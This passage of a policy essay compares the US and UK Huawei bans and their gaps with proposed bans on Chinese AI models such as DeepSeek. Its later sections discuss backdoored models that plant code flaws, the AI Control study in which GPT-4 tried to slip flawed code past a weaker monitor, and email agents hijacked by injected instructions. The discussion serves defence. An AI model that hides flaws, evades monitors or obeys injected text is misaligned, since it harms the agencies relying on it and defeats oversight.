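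Congress did not close the funding gap until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the remaining money. A radio spectrum auction then raised about $3.5 billion, most of which will repay the loan, according to Stan's *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B* (2026).

Once the money arrived, the carriers had until May 8, 2026, to finish. By mid-June they had completed 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30 percent of the costs it had accepted.

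Most of the other carriers got more time. The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four in June (Neenan 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*), and it had granted more by late September. About 35 percent of the carriers that filed recent progress reports had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others lacked workers, lost time to bad weather or were waiting for permits, including some for work on federal land.

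The FCC has also had trouble checking what happened to the old equipment. A provider in Utah agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for another company that had refused to let inspectors into two of its sites.

It is hard to say how much safer the networks have become. The FCC judges the program by how quickly it handles claims and how few improper payments it makes. Nobody can count any spying the program prevented, so the case for spending $5 billion still depends on the original argument about risk. Lawmakers made that argument "without much in the way of public evidence," according to Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear* (2024).

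Corrigan and colleagues link Huawei equipment to a years-long operation in which Chinese spies copied data from the African Union's headquarters. They also report that FBI investigators found that Huawei equipment near American military bases could intercept or disrupt military communications. That finding is about capability, but it is a good reason to start with the equipment near those bases. The program instead gave priority to companies with two million customers or fewer, wherever their equipment was.

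### The public bodies that kept buying

Section 889, the 2018 ban on Huawei and four other Chinese companies, binds federal agencies and their contractors, but it doesn't stop a state, city or school district from spending its own money on the same equipment. Corrigan and colleagues searched purchasing records gathered by the company GovSpend and found that at least 1,681 state and local bodies bought products or services tied to the five companies between 2015 and 2021, in 5,680 purchases worth about $45.2 million. Schools, colleges and universities made about three quarters of the purchases, and one university in Michigan spent $15.1 million, mostly on Huawei networking equipment.

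Most of these purchases were probably legal, since Section 889 did not apply to the buyers and many purchases came before it. Purchases fell after 2018. The true total is probably higher than the study's count, because GovSpend doesn't cover every public body, and those with more security expertise may publish less about what they buy.

Price was a large part of Hikvision's appeal. A basic camera cost about $90, less than half as much as similar Canadian, Japanese or South Korean models. A school's purchasing staff may also know little about security and choose the cheapest offer.

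In the vast majority of cases, the buyers dealt with a distributor rather than the Chinese manufacturer, so a ban on buying from the manufacturer would miss those purchases. Under a 2021 Texas law on critical infrastructure, for example, a state agency can't buy a camera from Hikvision but can buy the same camera from a local shop. Corrigan and colleagues concluded that a ban has to target the product rather than the seller. A law with the same loophole would be nearly useless against an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and offer it as a service.

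The Army, the Air Force and the Drug Enforcement Administration bought equipment covered by Section 889 after the ban took effect, in some cases reportedly through the government's own online store. Journalists and industry watchers discovered the purchases.

### Attacks through suppliers nobody had banned

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence used Orion to enter the networks of the US government. The attack had five steps:

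1. The hackers broke into SolarWinds and put a program on the machines that compiled Orion.
2. Whenever a build of Orion started, that program replaced one source file with an altered version, then put the original back.
3. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed.
4. The hidden code waited for up to two weeks and then contacted a server that the hackers controlled.
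5. The hackers picked the customers that interested them, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and moved further into their networks.

A reviewer who read Orion's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. The signature was also genuine, because SolarWinds had signed the altered program. A reproducible build on a separate, clean machine could have exposed the attack.

The other case involves Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government. In 2024 American officials disclosed that the group had broken into phone companies including AT&T and Verizon, and by the end of the year they had counted at least nine. The hackers took records of many people's calls, listened to the calls of a small number of people in government and politics, and obtained information about court-ordered surveillance. They mainly used stolen passwords and known flaws in equipment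 from Cisco and other American makers, and fixes for those flaws were often already available.

Excluding Russian and Chinese suppliers would have prevented neither attack. Two years before the Salt Typhoon disclosures, Corrigan and colleagues pointed out that ordinary breaches are often easier than attacks through a planted backdoor. They also carry less economic risk for the attacker's country, because a company caught planting backdoors would lose customers around the world.

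Despite the two attacks, excluding Huawei may still have made carriers safer. AT&T and Verizon had largely avoided Huawei, so the hackers had to work with the equipment that was there. A hostile supplier would have given them another way in, possibly one that no repair could close. It is harder to know whether carriers would have gained more security by spending $5 billion on repairs and better passwords, and the two attacks don't settle that question.

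Limiting what a product can reach would have helped in both the SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon breaches. In June 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking outgoing connections from SolarWinds' Orion software would have neutralized the malicious code, though it added that some agencies could not have worked that way. In one of the Salt Typhoon breaches, a single administrator's account could reach more than 100,000 routers, according to Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official. Setting such limits does not require predicting which supplier will cause trouble.

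### Britain limits Huawei, then removes it

In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei stay in its new 5G networks under three conditions. Phone companies had to keep "high risk" suppliers out of the network core, which directs traffic and manages customers' connections, and away from sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases. By 2023 they also had to limit those suppliers to 35 percent of the access network, the equipment that connects phones to masts.

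The government considered these limits "both necessary and proportionate," according to a text published by UK Parliament. Digital secretary Nicky Morgan wanted "world-class connectivity as soon as possible" without giving up security, according to IBC's *UK issues new rules on 5G deployments*. The NCSC's experts thought they could manage the risk, partly because of the inspections in Banbury. Another argument for the compromise was that having only one or two suppliers left creates a different vulnerability. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes this kind of risk management as the only way forward for a country that makes little of the technology itself.

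Australia had already rejected that approach. Mike Burgess, then head of its signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that the distinction between core and edge breaks down in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it.

On July 14, 2020, Britain changed its policy to bar companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and require them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* gives the American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply as the reason. The NCSC thought that even if Huawei found other chips or designed its own, it would be very hard to establish that they were secure.

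*The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* found this plausible but suggested that the January policy must have had "flimsy foundations." That is a little unfair, since the experts had warned in January that further sanctions could change their assessment. Segal, in *United Kingdom Bans Huawei 5G Networks*, says politics also played a part and mentions the pandemic and Hong Kong alongside the sanctions. Johnston (2020) reported in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* that the change would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years.

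Britain banned Huawei from 5G but only limited its use in full-fiber broadband, where it had managed the company's presence since 2005. It feared that a ban there would leave operators dependent on a single supplier. It told operators to move away from new Huawei equipment but still allowed the company a share of up to 35 percent, a limit much like the one it had just abandoned in 5G.

The July decision did not become legally binding until October 2022, when the government sent a formal direction to 35 operators under a new telecom security law. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), the direction kept the 2027 deadline but extended two earlier ones. Operators had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei from the core, 11 months longer than planned, and until October 2023 to meet the fiber cap. The pandemic and supply problems had delayed the work, and keeping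 the original dates could have caused network failures for a few operators. Operators that break the rules can be fined up to 10 percent of their turnover.

BT still missed the later deadline for its core network but said it would meet the 2027 deadline, according to TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*. Its mobile company EE had met the 35 percent cap on time, and most operators seemed to be on schedule in January 2024, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024).

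The public can't easily check their progress since then. Ofcom, the telecom regulator, collects progress figures and reports them to the minister. But when someone asked for a list of breaches by the four largest mobile companies, Ofcom replied in April that it did not hold one and that the technology ministry would (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It also warned that national security exceptions might apply to future requests.

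Britain's policy of limiting a supplier didn't last long enough to show much about whether such limits prevent spying. It did show a practical weakness, that the limits depend on the government being able to keep judging the product. When another country's sanctions forced Huawei to change its chips, years of inspection lost much of their value. An agency that has downloaded a model is less exposed to this problem, because sanctions on DeepSeek can't change the agency's copy. The agency would still need to start its tests again with the next version.

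### An untrusted model on an isolated machine

Running open weights on an isolated machine keeps an agency's data from the developer, but the agency must provide the hardware. DeepSeek's R1 takes up nearly 700 gigabytes even when each weight is stored in one byte, so running it requires a server with several expensive processors.

Isolation also doesn't prevent slanted answers or remove a backdoor. How much this matters depends on what the agency does with the output, as three uses of the same model show.

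| Use | What isolation does | What output checks do | What narrow permissions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize public documents | Hides which subjects officials are studying | Catch invented statements, but often miss omissions | Limit the harm to a misleading summary |
| Write code for a sensitive system | Keeps the existing code secret | Catch many flaws, but perhaps not all | Stop the model from installing its own code |
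| Act as an agent with credentials | Only partly possible | Help only if they come before the action | Limit what a hijacked agent can reach |

Suppose analysts use DeepSeek's R1 to summarize newspaper articles about Taiwan. The articles are public, so the main danger is a slanted summary, and DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government narratives. The agency can require the model to support each point with a quotation and have an ordinary program check that the quotation appears in the article. This catches invented quotations but not articles the model left out. To find omissions, analysts can read some of the articles themselves or compare R1's summary with one from an unrelated developer's model. The two models might still leave out the same things if one was trained on the other's answers.

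The model needs permission only to read the articles and write text. If an article contains hidden instructions, the worst they can produce is a bad summary. An analyst who uses that summary in a briefing could still mislead a minister, but people can find and correct the error.

Isolating a model that writes code for a sensitive system protects the buyer less than it seems to, because the code runs on a different machine. A flaw in a program for paying soldiers would be just as harmful whether or not the model that wrote it was isolated.

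The agency has an advantage because it can read the code. A reviewer could spot a blatant flaw like the exemption for "Acme," but subtler ones look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches each planted flaw 80 percent of the time and the model's code contains ten. The chance of catching them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, and a single missed flaw may be enough for an attacker. But the chance of missing all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so a developer who planted that many would almost certainly arouse suspicion.

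A trusted model can help the reviewer. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs, some with deliberate flaws, and had an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5, rate how suspicious each one looked. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the suspicious parts. This worked substantially better than simpler methods, even when the researchers had GPT-4 try to get around the checks. But the programs were short exercises, and a dishonest model would have many more places to hide a flaw in a large military system.

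Narrow permissions let a model propose a code change but not install it. A person or a separate system has to test and approve the change first. An agency could reasonably keep an untrusted model entirely out of the most sensitive code, such as encryption or password checking, much as Britain kept Huawei out of the network core.

An AI agent that handles officials' email needs a password and a connection to the mail system, so the agency can't isolate it completely. The agency can block all its other connections, but email itself can carry data out. The agent also reads messages from strangers, which may contain malicious instructions, and DeepSeek's models have proved much easier to hijack with such instructions than leading American ones.

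Checking the output afterward helps little if the agent has already sent a confidential file. Someone has to approve such actions in advance, and an official who approves hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully. Permissions are more reliable because the mail system enforces them regardless of the model's output. The agency can give the agent its own account instead of an official's, let it write drafts but not send them, and make its credentials expire when the task ends.

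The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an AI agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, read text from outsiders and send messages out. An attacker who can write to such an agent may be able to make it send the private data. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks that route. An agent that sorts incoming mail but can't send any is much safer, though less useful, and it could still misfile or delete messages if it has permission.

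Burgess's objection to Britain's 5G policy also applies to AI agents. If a model can use one system to get into others, it is hard to keep harmless jobs separate from sensitive ones. An agency that can't separate them should choose a model it has better reasons to trust, and still restrict its permissions.

### What a ban on Chinese models costs

Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a phone network, which requires crews to remove and install equipment. Many programs can switch models with a change of settings, although the agency has to repeat its tests and any fine-tuning. If the permitted models are more expensive or do the job less well, that is a bigger problem than the switch itself.

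American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheaper and almost as good as domestic ones, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026 after the release of a new Kimi model. There were still few powerful American open-weight models. But a cheaper model doesn't always make the finished job cheaper, and DeepSeek's models did worse on cost than American ones in the government's 2025 tests.

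A government that gives up the strongest open-weight models loses some independence and spends more money. An agency that stops using R1 may turn to a hosted American model and then risk the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic. It could avoid such a dispute by using an American open-weight model that is good enough for the task, or by paying a supplier to install a closed model on government machines.

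A ban that binds only government agencies may also affect private companies. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) describes how the October 2026 order could influence software firms and cloud providers. A company that sells to both government and private customers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek for everyone than to maintain two versions of its product.

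According to Axios, Trump administration officials discussed going further by putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a license. They also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies could guarantee security and accept liability for a breach. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped these plans, but interest in a ban revived in July.

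The guarantee would have amounted to a ban, because no company can prove that a large model has no backdoor. Liability alone would have been milder, because a host could have decided whether the savings were worth the risk, and would have had a reason to isolate the model and limit its use.

Some supporters of a ban would profit from it. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, those laboratories or their allies proposed banning open-source models. The security concerns may still be valid, but officials have reason to ask for evidence about the models from someone with no financial stake in the decision.

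### A clear ban or rules graded by use?

The best argument for a clear ban is that people can follow it. A school district or small agency can check whether a product is on a list, but it probably has nobody who can judge what an AI agent might do with a mailbox. Corrigan and colleagues advised states and cities to follow federal decisions about foreign technology for much the same reason. A ban also keeps working when the way a tool is used changes. A tool approved for summarizing news may be given access to internal files a year later for convenience, and nobody may remember that it was approved on the condition that it had no such access.

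A ban by supplier leaves every other supplier unrestricted, and the SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon hacks both relied on products that buyers trusted. Rules that vary with how a model is used would apply to American models as well. An agency would have to review any code that a model writes for a sensitive system and limit what any AI agent can access. Such rules would also let analysts use a cheap Chinese model for work in which it could do little harm. Corrigan and colleagues criticized Section 889's "one-size-fits-all approach" because the same product may be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another.

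Graded rules are better where an agency has the staff to enforce them, but many agencies do not. Homeland Security could allow for both situations within its existing DeepSeek order by publishing a standard exception for a few low-risk uses, such as summarizing public documents on an isolated machine with no tools, instead of deciding every exception separately. The exception would list the conditions an inspector would check. The ban would still cover agents with credentials, code for sensitive systems, and any agency that could not meet the conditions.
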